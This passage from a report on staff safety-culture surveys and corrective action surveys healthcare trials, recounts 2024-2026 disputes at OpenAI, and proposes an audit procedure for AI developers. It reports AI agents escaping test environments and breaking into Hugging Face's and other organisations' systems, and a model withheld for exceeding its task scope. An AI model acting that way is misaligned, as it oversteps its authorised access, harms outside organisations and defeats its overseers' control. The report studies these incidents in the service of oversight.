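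Thomas and colleagues (2005) tested visits in which senior managers asked staff about safety (*The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*). They randomly assigned 23 clinical units in one hospital to receive the visits or to carry on as before.

| Nurses' safety climate score (out of 100) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Units with visits | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| Units without visits | 79.0 | 77.9 |

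The final difference of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance. Nurses who had taken part in a visit scored 81.0, compared with 74.9 for nurses in the other units who had not. The visits may not explain this gap, because the researchers randomly assigned units rather than individual nurses, and the nurses who took part may already have thought well of management.

A Dutch trial came closer to testing whether discussing survey results helps. Verbakel and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of patient safety culture interventions on incident reporting in general practice*, divided 30 family-doctor practices into three groups. One group filled in a safety-culture questionnaire, another filled it in and also held a workshop, and the third did neither. Over the following year, the workshop practices reported 224 incidents and the questionnaire-only practices reported 82. After adjustment for differences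 between practices, the workshop group reported an estimated 42 times as many incidents as the control group, though this estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range of about 10 to 178 times. Culture scores did not differ significantly between the three groups at the end, so a repeat survey alone would not have shown any effect of the workshops.

The strongest results for patient outcomes come from programmes that combined work on culture with specific clinical changes. Marsteller and colleagues (2012) ran a randomised trial in 45 American intensive care units. Staff learned to identify hazards, worked with a senior executive to remove them, and followed a set of steps to prevent infections from catheters placed in large veins. Infections fell from 4.48 to 1.33 per 1,000 days of catheter use in units that had started the programme, and from 2.71 to 2.16 in units still waiting to start.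 The trial is good evidence that the package works, but it doesn't show how much the culture work contributed.

Norwegian research on a surgical checklist suggests that surgical teams can make patients safer without rating their hospital's safety culture much higher, so the clinical steps may matter more than the culture. Haugen and colleagues (2015) found that complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent of operations when two hospitals introduced the checklist in stages. An earlier study at one of those hospitals (Haugen and colleagues, 2013) found that the checklist had only a limited effect on safety-culture scores.

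These findings support changing a specific procedure, such as who checks a test result before launch, rather than running a general campaign to improve attitudes. None of the trials measured whether office workers would warn executives about a product, so their effect sizes can't be applied to an AI developer.

### How a repeat survey can mislead

Most organisations will have no control group and can only compare a second set of survey answers with the first. The comparison is still worth making, but scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the repair.

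Staff turnover can improve a survey result even if the company has repaired nothing. In the invented team of 40 testers, 14 would hold back a concern. Suppose eight of those 14 resign and the company replaces them with eight people who have never seen anybody punished, one of whom would stay silent. The number holding back falls from 14 to seven, or from 35 to 17.5 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind and the company has lost the people with the most to say. To detect this, the company can ask respondents whether they joined before or after the first survey, as long as both groups are large enough to protect anonymity. It should also interview leavers.

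Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, can also make a repair seem to have worked. Suppose again that a company has 60 equally healthy teams, each with 25 respondents who have an 85 per cent chance of agreeing that they can raise concerns without fear. By chance alone, the six lowest teams will score about 72 per cent on average. If the company gives those teams a workshop and surveys a fresh sample, they will score about 85 per cent even if the workshop does nothing, and it will seem to have raised scores by 13 points. The effect is smaller when the same people answer twice and mostly keep their views, but any bias still makes the workshop look more effective than it was. Regression to the mean may have slightly affected the infection trial, since the units that started first also had the higher initial rate.

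If a company has more low-scoring teams than it can help at once, it can choose at random which to help first and compare them with the rest. Making a team wait would be wrong where staff report retaliation, which needs an immediate response. For a single team, a third survey is the simplest safeguard against a lucky result, which is unlikely to repeat.

Managers who know which question they scored badly on last time may also coach their staff before the next survey. An outside survey with similar questions offers a check. The inquiry asked Commonwealth Bank staff whether colleagues often got defensive when challenged. Laker and colleagues report that the answers differed more from the bank's internal survey than those to any other question. They don't say that anyone had coached the staff, and the two surveys may have reached different people. Still, employees seem to have told the inquiry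 something that the bank's own survey had largely missed.

An increase in reported concerns can mean that people trust the process more, rather than that the company has become more dangerous. Suppose testers raise six concerns in the year before the new pause rule and 20 in the year after. If four concerns were serious in each year, and testers waited five weeks on average to raise them before the rule and one week after it, the more likely explanation is that people now trust the process enough to report small doubts and to report serious ones early. If serious concerns had risen from four to 15, the board couldn't assume that trust was the reason, and someone would have to examine the 15 cases.

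## How AI developers have handled concerns and adverse findings

No AI developer appears to have released a safety-culture survey, and none has published anything like the 13 reports in which Promontory tracked the Commonwealth Bank's remedial work. Outsiders therefore have to rely on resignation letters, disputed dismissals, court papers and company statements to judge how these companies treat concerns.

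Former employees can describe in detail what they saw, but they aren't a representative sample of staff, because contented employees mostly stay and frightened ones mostly keep quiet. The claims in a lawsuit are one side's account until a court has tested them. A company's statement is good evidence of what it has promised, but it is weaker support for claims about what it has done. None of these sources can show what share of staff would hold back a concern.

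Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI. The company may have had more problems than its rivals, or its people may have been more willing to talk. If a developer's staff never complain in public, its culture may be healthier than OpenAI's, or they may be much more afraid to speak. The amount of public criticism is therefore a poor basis for ranking companies.

### The complaints of 2024

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. He said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he also complained that his team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised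 it 20 per cent of the company's total. This complaint was easier to verify than the one about priorities, because OpenAI could have checked it against its usage records. OpenAI closed the team that month and said it would spread the work across its research.

Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI. The company had reportedly fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Another, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up his shares to stay free to criticise the company.

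From at least 2019, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned, which often made up most of their pay, unless they signed exit agreements promising never to criticise the company. After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release most former employees from them.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

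In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had too much influence over decisions about what to publish. This is narrower than what the NRC means by the term, because a researcher who cannot publish a warning may still be able to give it to her manager.

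OpenAI's written protections have improved since then. The company now publishes its whistleblowing policy and, as the Future of Life Institute noted, promises to track, investigate and correct the breaches that staff report. It has not publicly disclosed how many reports it receives, how long it takes to handle them or what it corrects, so outsiders can't tell how well it keeps the promise. The policy is also a poor fit for a complaint like Leike's, which was that OpenAI's leaders had chosen the wrong priorities. An investigator looking for a broken rule might not find one.

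### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said they had broken company policy by handling sensitive information outside the proper procedures, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI had communicated them, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They said that until the week before, staff could disagree openly and managers encouraged them to consult outside safety organisations.

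Korbak, METR's main contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. He says OpenAI did not tell him what he had done wrong and gave him nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Researchers monitor this largely by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

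Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability. He says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies. In the letter, the three say that he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

Wang had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove that access once she no longer needed it, but IT did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again. If that is the whole story, she lost her job over the consequences of a fault that she had reported and the company had not fixed.

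In a note on 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the decisions to fire the researchers had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI forgives mistakes made in good faith, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising a concern. They described internal debates about safety as daily, spirited and often highly critical.

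The company did not give more detail about what the three had done, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Employers often have good reasons to withhold such details, which may be confidential or damage the people concerned. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July after serving as its "chief futurist", accepted that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he argued that nobody could judge whether such a drastic step was justified without knowing what kind of information was involved, 凤凰网 reports.

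An independent reviewer could test OpenAI's explanation without publishing any secrets by comparing the three dismissed employees with employees outside safety who had mishandled similar information. The explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had dismissed the others too, and much weaker if it had only warned them. OpenAI also accused safety researchers of leaking in 2024, but that does not settle whether its explanation is true. People whose work involves talking to outsiders have more chances to break confidentiality rules, and those rules also give a company a convenient reason to remove its critics.

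It is harder to establish whether the dismissals frightened anyone. The three researchers are reporting their colleagues' feelings, and they don't say how many they heard from. OpenAI's research leaders are no better placed to know, because frightened staff would be unlikely to confide in them. An outside body could ask staff, in a short confidential survey, whether they have held back a concern since 1 October.

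Some evidence suggests that staff were willing to speak before then. In their letter, the researchers mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. People tend to sign petitions they already agree with, so this one can't show what proportion of the workforce felt free to speak. It also dealt with the pace of the whole industry, and an employee might sign it readily but still hesitate to tell her manager that a test was inadequate.

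The researchers' most practical request in the letter was for OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, everyone would be "left guessing where the line is". A clear rule would help even if OpenAI was right about all three. The researchers also feared that the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. It has not done so, and METR was one of the four assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements in November.

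The researchers had written to bodies that oversee or advise OpenAI's management, but the public reply came from OpenAI's research leaders. The Safety and Security Committee may have looked into the dismissals privately. If it did, telling staff would reassure them more than another statement from the managers whose decision was in dispute.

### David Robinson's essay

On 3 October, *The Atlantic* published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" by David Robinson. He had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models, according to *The Indian Express* ("OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'").

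Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him attributing the practice to a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wanted AI companies to draw more on the safety expertise of other industries and to develop new science for ensuring that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching. According to People Matters, he wrote that AI companies should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy and planning that one human error cannot cause a disaster.

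OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. ITPro reports that OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the system did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

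This answers the suggestion that OpenAI never slows down, but it only partly answers Robinson. A company can pause after every incident and still rely on incidents to find weaknesses in its safeguards. A better reply would list problems that OpenAI had found and fixed before any incident, and OpenAI may well have such examples.

Robinson oversaw a dozen safety reports, which gave him a good view of how the company prepares for launches, but his is still one person's account. Some readers quoted by 凤凰网 wanted departing AI employees to disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have already cashed in. Shares could bias a critic in either direction, because someone who has sold them can afford to speak and someone who still holds them loses money if the criticism is believed.

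Robinson criticises haste and overconfidence more than retaliation, and a company can launch too early even if its staff can speak freely. But he also considered staying to fight for a change in thinking, and concluded that the speed of work made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If someone who had helped write the safety framework saw so little chance of being heard, junior colleagues may have seen even less.

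### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which its AI agents got out of control. He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a large number of people.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development above safety and accountability. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

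If nobody at OpenAI noticed those signs, the company had a monitoring problem, which better software and more staff might fix. It had a cultural problem if an engineer noticed them and her managers told her to carry on. The state can argue that the safeguards were inadequate in either case, but its claim about culture needs evidence of what people knew and how they responded.

No court has ruled on any of this. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that nobody has confirmed they were 80 separate cyberattacks. A high count could reflect poor control or careful record-keeping, as with incident reports at a nuclear site.

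OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with the problem since July. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he cited a technical report, an independent report, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards across OpenAI's research systems. He complained that California's suit singles out OpenAI for a difficulty that every major AI company has identified. That is a fair point about how AI agents behave, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI's managers acted on the warnings they had.

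The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which would do little to change OpenAI's incentives. A court could count violations very differently. The state is also seeking any profits from unlawful conduct and a court order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. An order with deadlines and an outside verifier would work more like the Commonwealth Bank's enforceable undertaking.

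If the case goes far enough for the two sides to exchange evidence, the state could ask for internal messages, records of concerns and any staff surveys. These would reveal far more about OpenAI's culture than the opening allegations do.

### What OpenAI did with adverse findings

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month Leike resigned. According to Quartz, OpenAI said it would carry out the committee's recommendations, which followed a 90-day review and covered five areas: governance, security, transparency, work with outside organisations, and a single framework for safety and security. None of these dealt directly with the complaints staff had made that spring about resources, priorities and freedom to speak.

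OpenAI announced further measures after agents it was testing escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. It promised tighter controls on agents, "more isolated" test environments and more money for intervening quickly when agents misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In September it added a framework for disclosing such incidents, under which it would favour transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

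For each of the 2024 recommendations and 2026 measures, the table lists the details an outsider would need to follow the corrective action. A dash means the company statements and press reports cited for that action do not give that detail. OpenAI's longer documents, including its technical report on the attack, may fill some of the gaps, and a company may track details internally without publishing them.

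| Specific action | Named owner | Deadline | Outside verification | Later public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: let a board committee delay launches | Zico Kolter chairs the committee | In force when announced | — | By 2025 the committee could also reverse decisions about safeguards |
| 2024: staff security teams around the clock | — | — | — | — |
| 2024: find more ways to explain safety work | — | — | — | OpenAI still publishes safety reports, including one on GPT-6 Astra |
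| 2024: have independent groups assess more models | — | — | — | OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026 |
| 2024: build one framework for safety and security | — | — | — | OpenAI issued a revised safety framework in April 2025 |
| 2026: isolate test environments and control agents more tightly | — | — | METR investigated the attack, before anyone could judge the repairs | OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards |
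| 2026: intervene faster when agents misbehave | — | — | METR plans to assess monitoring, once it agrees the scope with OpenAI | OpenAI says it is improving real-time monitoring |
| 2026: disclose incidents more readily | — | — | — | California alleges that OpenAI has withheld details of incidents |
| 2026: bring in embedded assessors | Sam Altman made the promise | "In the coming weeks", as of 9 October | The assessors will publish some findings | OpenAI announced the first four in November |

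Seven of the nine actions in the table have neither an owner nor a deadline. The two people named are not quite owners in the sense of a corrective action programme. Kolter chairs the body that oversees launches, and Altman made a public promise that other people had to carry out. Six actions have no outside verification, and the entries for the other three describe either an investigation of the original failure or checks that have not yet happened.

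Only one cell in the last column is empty, but most of the others show only that a measure exists or that OpenAI says it has acted. For example, a revised framework fulfils a recommendation to revise it. An effectiveness review would examine whether safety and security staff now work together better, which the revision alone doesn't show.

The committee's advice on security is hard to judge for a similar reason. OpenAI said it would staff its security operations day and night, and less than two years later it lost control of hundreds of agents without noticing, if California's account is right. OpenAI may still have carried out the recommendation, with the new teams watching for outside intruders rather than for agents trying to get out. If it had published a target, such as detecting any unauthorised outbound connection within an hour, outsiders could have told whether the measure had failed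 or had been aimed at a different danger.

The embedded assessors are the easiest case to follow. Altman promised them on 12 September, the research leaders repeated the promise on 9 October with a rough timetable, and OpenAI announced the agreements in mid-November, in line with that timetable. Critics could compare the terms with Altman's words only because OpenAI had made a specific promise and published the outcome.

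Reorganisation makes missing owners a bigger problem, because an action assigned to a team has no owner once the team is gone, unless somebody reassigns it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader resigned, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company also broke up that team in 2026, which it described as streamlining. The same people may be doing the same work in other departments, but the public record does not show whether anybody reassigned any actions that belonged to these teams.

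OpenAI also paused some of its training in August and September, an interim measure like the second observer at the nuclear plant. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That condition is sensible, but OpenAI itself decides when it has met it, whereas at the Commonwealth Bank the regulator decided when to remove the capital add-on.

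### Anthropic's pauses and its roadmap

Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside firms and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

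Both steps reduce the immediate danger but have drawbacks. Halting outside evaluations prevents another accident during testing, but it also cuts off a source of unwelcome findings, so the company needs another source in the meantime.

For longer-term work, Anthropic has a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which has been part of its safety policy since February 2026. A roadmap sets out what a company plans to do, whereas a corrective action programme starts from what went wrong. The two can overlap, but a company that wrote its roadmap before its latest incident could meet every goal without addressing the incident's cause. It could connect the two by numbering each incident and recording which roadmap goal, if any, addresses its cause. Incidents with no matching goal would need their own action, with an owner and a date.

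## How an AI developer could run the process

No AI developer appears to have published a procedure for surveying its staff about safety and acting on the results. Researchers have worked out some parts of such a procedure, and older industries have tested others. The design below combines them. Any rule without a named source is a new proposal, and nobody has tried the whole design at an AI company.

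The closest published model is internal audit, a department that checks how well a company manages its risks and reports to the board instead of the executives. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of setting one up. It does not discuss staff surveys, but a developer running a survey also has to decide who does the work, how often, and who sees the evidence.

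### Who commissions the survey and who holds the answers

A board committee with no executives on it should commission the survey, because executives are among the people staff will be rating. The committee should approve the questions, triggers and budget before anyone sees a result. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the EU's Code of Practice and California law, includes a board-level committee that meets at least quarterly. This committee can take concerns to the rest of the board without going through the chief executive. The template also includes regular anonymous staff surveys, but no rule for responding to bad results. METR says the template does not represent its recommendations.

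*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that directors need their own source of information because most of them work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. It describes a useful division of labour in which the chief risk officer reports how large the risks are and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. A risk report can describe every test accurately and still mislead the board if testers are keeping doubts to themselves.

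The head of internal audit should therefore manage the survey, while an outside firm sends it out and keeps the raw answers. Gomez and colleagues think this kind of mix works best for audits, because insiders know how the company works and outsiders add expertise and credibility. They also warn of a conflict of interest when an outside auditor sells consultancy to the same client, so the survey firm should sell the company nothing else. Only the committee should be able to renew or end the firm's contract, and the firm should be free to say publicly if anyone presses it to change a result. None of the 12 company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated included a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

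The firm would give the company results only for groups of at least ten, the minimum ONR uses, and would destroy individual answers after two years. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 experts on how AI companies should manage risk. They collected opinions in one questionnaire and names in another, a precaution the firm could easily copy. They did not publish the written comments or the demographic data. The firm should also avoid using the company's own models to analyse comments, because the company might be able to retrieve whatever the firm typed in.

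Senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and few people understand both auditing and AI. A company that recruits auditors from its research teams should make them wait before they examine anything they helped to design. A company with no auditors can hire a firm to do all its internal audits at first. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Monzo, a British bank that outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

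### How often to ask

Gomez and colleagues treat a yearly audit as the baseline for high-risk areas. They think this pace suits governance best, because decision-making rules change more slowly than models. The firm could also run a full staff survey once a year. In each of the other three quarters, it could send two of the questions to a different third of the staff, so that everyone also gets one short survey a year. At a company of 1,500 people, 500 answers would be enough to show a company-wide fall of about five percentage points, but too few to judge a single team.

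Three kinds of event should prompt an extra round within three weeks:

- a serious incident or near miss, after which staff can report whether anyone saw warning signs and what happened to the warning;
- the dismissal or demotion of someone who had raised a safety concern or worked with outside evaluators;
- a reorganisation that closes, splits or moves a team that tests or monitors models.

An extra survey round needs only three or four questions. It should go to everyone in the affected department and to one comparable department, so the company can tell a local problem from a general change in mood. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 would have warranted such a round.

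### Ten questions for staff at an AI developer

The questionnaire would open by defining a safety concern as any doubt about whether a model, a test or a safeguard is good enough for what the company plans to do next. People often have doubts before they have proof, so the definition would not require proof.

| Question | What a bad answer may mean |
|---|---|
| 1. I would raise a safety concern even if it might delay a launch. | Fear, or a belief that speaking up is pointless |
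| 2. A serious doubt from someone at my level could delay a release. | Only senior people can slow a launch |
| 3. A serious doubt from someone at my level could pause a training run. | Cost or prestige protects large runs from challenge |
| 4. The people who decide on releases see our evaluation results unaltered. | Managers soften results on the way up |
| 5. My team had enough time to finish its planned safety work on the latest model. | Launch dates cut testing short |
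| 6. The last safety concern I know about got an answer with reasons. | Concerns disappear after someone reports them |
| 7. I know which outside safety organisations I may talk to, and about what. | Staff avoid legitimate contact because the rules are unclear |
| 8. In the past six months, have you held back a safety concern? | A chilled work environment |
| 9. In the past six months, has anyone pressed you to change or leave out an evaluation result for reasons other than accuracy? | Pressure on the evidence behind a decision |
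| 10. In the past six months, have you seen someone bypass a safeguard without approval? | Safeguards get in the way of the work, or people ignore them |

Respondents rate the first seven items, which are statements, on a five-point scale or choose "don't know". They answer the last three with "yes", "no" or "prefer not to say". Anyone who answers yes to any of these can name the model involved and exchange anonymous messages with the survey firm.

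The fourth and ninth questions address a conflict of interest described in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The people who build a model often evaluate it too, and because they want to release it quickly, they may unknowingly play down a worrying result. The second and third questions are separate because a company may let staff challenge a product launch but not a large training run.

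Nobody has validated these questions. Before using them, a company should ask a dozen employees to think aloud as they answer, as the Manchester researchers did with nuclear workers, to find terms that people interpret differently. For example, "evaluation result" may mean a single score to one researcher and a written conclusion to another. The full questionnaire would take each employee about five minutes, or 125 working hours in total at a company of 1,500.

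### Triggers, deadlines and holds

If a result meets a trigger, the survey firm would report it to the head of internal audit and the committee's chair within one working day. The deadlines below run from that report.

| Result | First response | Deadline | Hold on a release or training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of a team would not raise a concern that might delay a launch | Interim measure, then protected interviews | 5 working days for the measure, 30 days for the interviews | Yes, if the decision relies on the team's work |
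| A team scores 20 points or more below the company | Internal audit reads a summary of comments and offers private conversations | 30 days | No |
| The company falls 5 points, or a large department 10, since the last survey or the first | Independent review | 8 weeks | No |
| Someone reports pressure to change an evaluation result | A person outside the team compares the original results with what executives saw | 5 working days | Yes, for the model named |
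| Someone reports a bypassed safeguard | Security staff check the logs and restore the safeguard | 2 working days | Yes, for any work the safeguard protects |
| Someone reports retaliation | An outside investigator invites the whole department to talk, and a senior lawyer must approve any dismissal or demotion there | 5 working days | Only if the person had questioned a pending decision |
| A team's response rate is 20 points or more below the company's | Internal audit checks the team's workload and offers outside interviews | 30 days | No |

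The deadlines are proposals, except that eight weeks is the upper end of the range Gomez and colleagues give for a rapid review.

A hold would apply only where a result casts doubt on evidence that executives are about to rely on. It would end once the interim measure was in place, even if the cause was still unknown. The committee's chair could lift it earlier by giving the whole board written reasons. If it lasted more than ten working days, the committee would have to meet and decide whether to continue it.

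Some anonymous reports will be mistaken, and the company can't stop all its work for each one. When a respondent doesn't name a model, internal audit could instead check a random sample of the results for every model awaiting release.

Pausing a training run can waste a lot of expensive computing time. To avoid this, a developer could have a hold take effect at the next scheduled evaluation. METR's template schedules quick evaluations during development, for example each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, or before a model gets new tools. Training would continue until the next evaluation but go no further without the interim measure. If a safeguard has been bypassed, however, the affected work should stop at once, because the danger may already be present.

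Most companies could add this rule to their existing process for deciding whether to proceed with development or release. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, 10 of the 12 frameworks scored at least 50 per cent for their rules on that decision. As part of the decision, a company could check whether any team whose work it is relying on has met a trigger.

### Why the safety team should not own the repair

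A safety team is usually the wrong owner for a finding about safety culture, because it usually can't move a launch date, change a bonus or reverse a demotion in another department. Its members understand the problem and probably care about it more than anyone else, but they would have to spend months asking other managers for favours, and the company's records would show them as responsible for the delay. They may also be the people who are afraid to raise concerns.

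The owner of an adverse result should be the executive who controls its cause. A simple way to find that person is to ask who could remove the cause by signing something. The European Commission's Code of Practice takes a similar approach to risks from models, assigning them to executives who run research or product development. METR's template bars the chief risk officer from owning those risks.

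Internal audit should decide when to close the action, and the safety team can help design the fix. If the cause lies with the chief executive, he or she should still be responsible for the action, but the committee should get advice from an outside assessor before closing it.

### One team from first survey to second

The invented company with 40 testers surveys its staff from 11 to 22 January 2027. On 25 January the survey firm finds that 14 of the testers (35 per cent) would not raise a concern that might delay a launch. This meets the first trigger in the table, so the firm tells the head of internal audit and the committee's chair the same day.

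The company plans to launch a model on 3 February, and executives are relying on this team's reports. The chair puts the launch on hold. From 1 February, an engineer outside the team's chain of command privately asks each tester whether they have doubts about the model. Two testers separately mention a test that the team cut short. The team runs it in full and finds nothing wrong, so the delay turns out to have been unnecessary, though nobody could have known that on 3 February. The company launches the model on 9 February, six days late.

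Meanwhile, two outside interviewers offer every tester a 45-minute conversation away from the office. The interviews take up to 30 hours of the team's time, but inviting all 40 testers means nobody stands out for having gone. The company promises in writing not to ask who said what, and not to punish anyone for honest mistakes they describe. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists blame as "the enemy of safety" and recommends a just culture, which balances safety with accountability. The promise therefore doesn't cover deliberately falsifying results. The interviewers explain this at the start and say that they will have to report any immediate danger.

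By 24 February, 34 testers have talked to the interviewers, and 21 have brought up the colleague who lost her position as team lead after delaying a launch. The interviewers then read the records. The official reason for the demotion was a reorganisation, but it happened in the same week as the delay, and the manager who decided on both had a bonus that depended on the launch date. This doesn't prove that he was punishing her, and an outside lawyer looks into that separately. The testers' fear is real either way, so the company addresses it without waiting for the lawyer's conclusion.

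On 10 March the committee approves two corrective actions.

| Action | Owner | Due date | Evidence needed for closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tester may pause a launch for two days, and the chief risk officer decides what happens next | Ana Ruiz, chief operating officer, who controls the launch procedure | 30 April 2027 | Signed procedure and a successful trial run |
| Remove launch dates from the bonus terms of everyone who manages testers | Daniel Osei, chief product officer, who sets those bonuses | 31 May 2027 | New signed terms, which internal audit compares with the payroll system |

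Ruiz submits her evidence on 26 April. Internal audit runs its own trial, but the tester's request goes to the launch manager because nobody has changed the address on the form, so audit refuses to close the action. Ruiz has the form corrected, a second trial succeeds on 29 April, and audit closes the action the next day. Osei finishes his action in May.

In October internal audit reviews what has happened since. Testers have paused both launches planned after April, and one pause uncovered a faulty test. The survey firm repeats the original question, and 6 of the 40 testers say they would still hold back. The firm checks that the improvement isn't just due to new recruits.

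Six testers are 15 per cent of the team, too few to meet the trigger. But the company had set a target of no more than four, so the audit team reopens the finding. In new interviews, testers mention that the first person to request a pause has since been given only routine work. The committee assigns a third action, on how managers share out projects. The committee can't judge the change to bonuses until early 2028, when the audit team can check whether a manager whose launch slipped was paid less.

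### Who sees the results

| Audience | What they see | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Company and department results within 30 days of the survey closing, then each action with its owner and deadline | Individual comments and interview evidence |
| Board committee | All group results, triggers, holds, waivers, and late or reopened actions | Names and individual answers |
| Regulators | A yearly summary of results, holds and repairs, with more detail on request | Names and individual answers |
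| Public | The questions, response rate, company-wide scores, number of triggers, and number of late or reopened actions | Results for teams and departments |

Executives should normally see the same group results as the committee, except for some findings about themselves. Under METR's template, the company shares staff disclosures with every officer and director at least quarterly, but withholds from each of them any that allege wrongdoing by that person. Similarly, the testers' manager should not read findings about himself while the interviews are under way.

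The EU's AI Office can already ask companies that signed the Code for records of their main risk decisions, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what they send. METR's template also includes a quarterly report to the authorities on risks from models used internally, and METR links this report to a similar duty in California law. A company could state in that report whether any team monitoring those models had met a trigger.

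The first developer to publish its scores would risk looking worse in the press than rivals that had published nothing, even if it scored 80 per cent. Companies could avoid this by agreeing on a few common questions and publishing the results on the same day, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. They should also publish response rates and have an outside firm confirm the figures. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that "safetywashing" can undermine real efforts to improve safety, and publishing a flattering score without explanation would be an easy way to do it.

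### Small teams can be identified

Some of the most important teams at an AI developer are very small. Merging their survey answers with another team's keeps their scores confidential, but readers can still identify someone from an account that only that person could have given. Interviewers should therefore talk to everyone on the team and report only those causes of a poor result that several members mention.

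The remedy may still reveal who raised a problem. If a manager's bonus terms change a month after his team's interviews, he will probably guess why. Interviewers should therefore ask people which remedies would expose them. The company can also often apply a change to every manager in a similar post, as Osei did. These steps make exposure less likely but can't rule it out, so some members of very small teams will be safer using an anonymous channel separate from the survey.

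### Courts can see written findings

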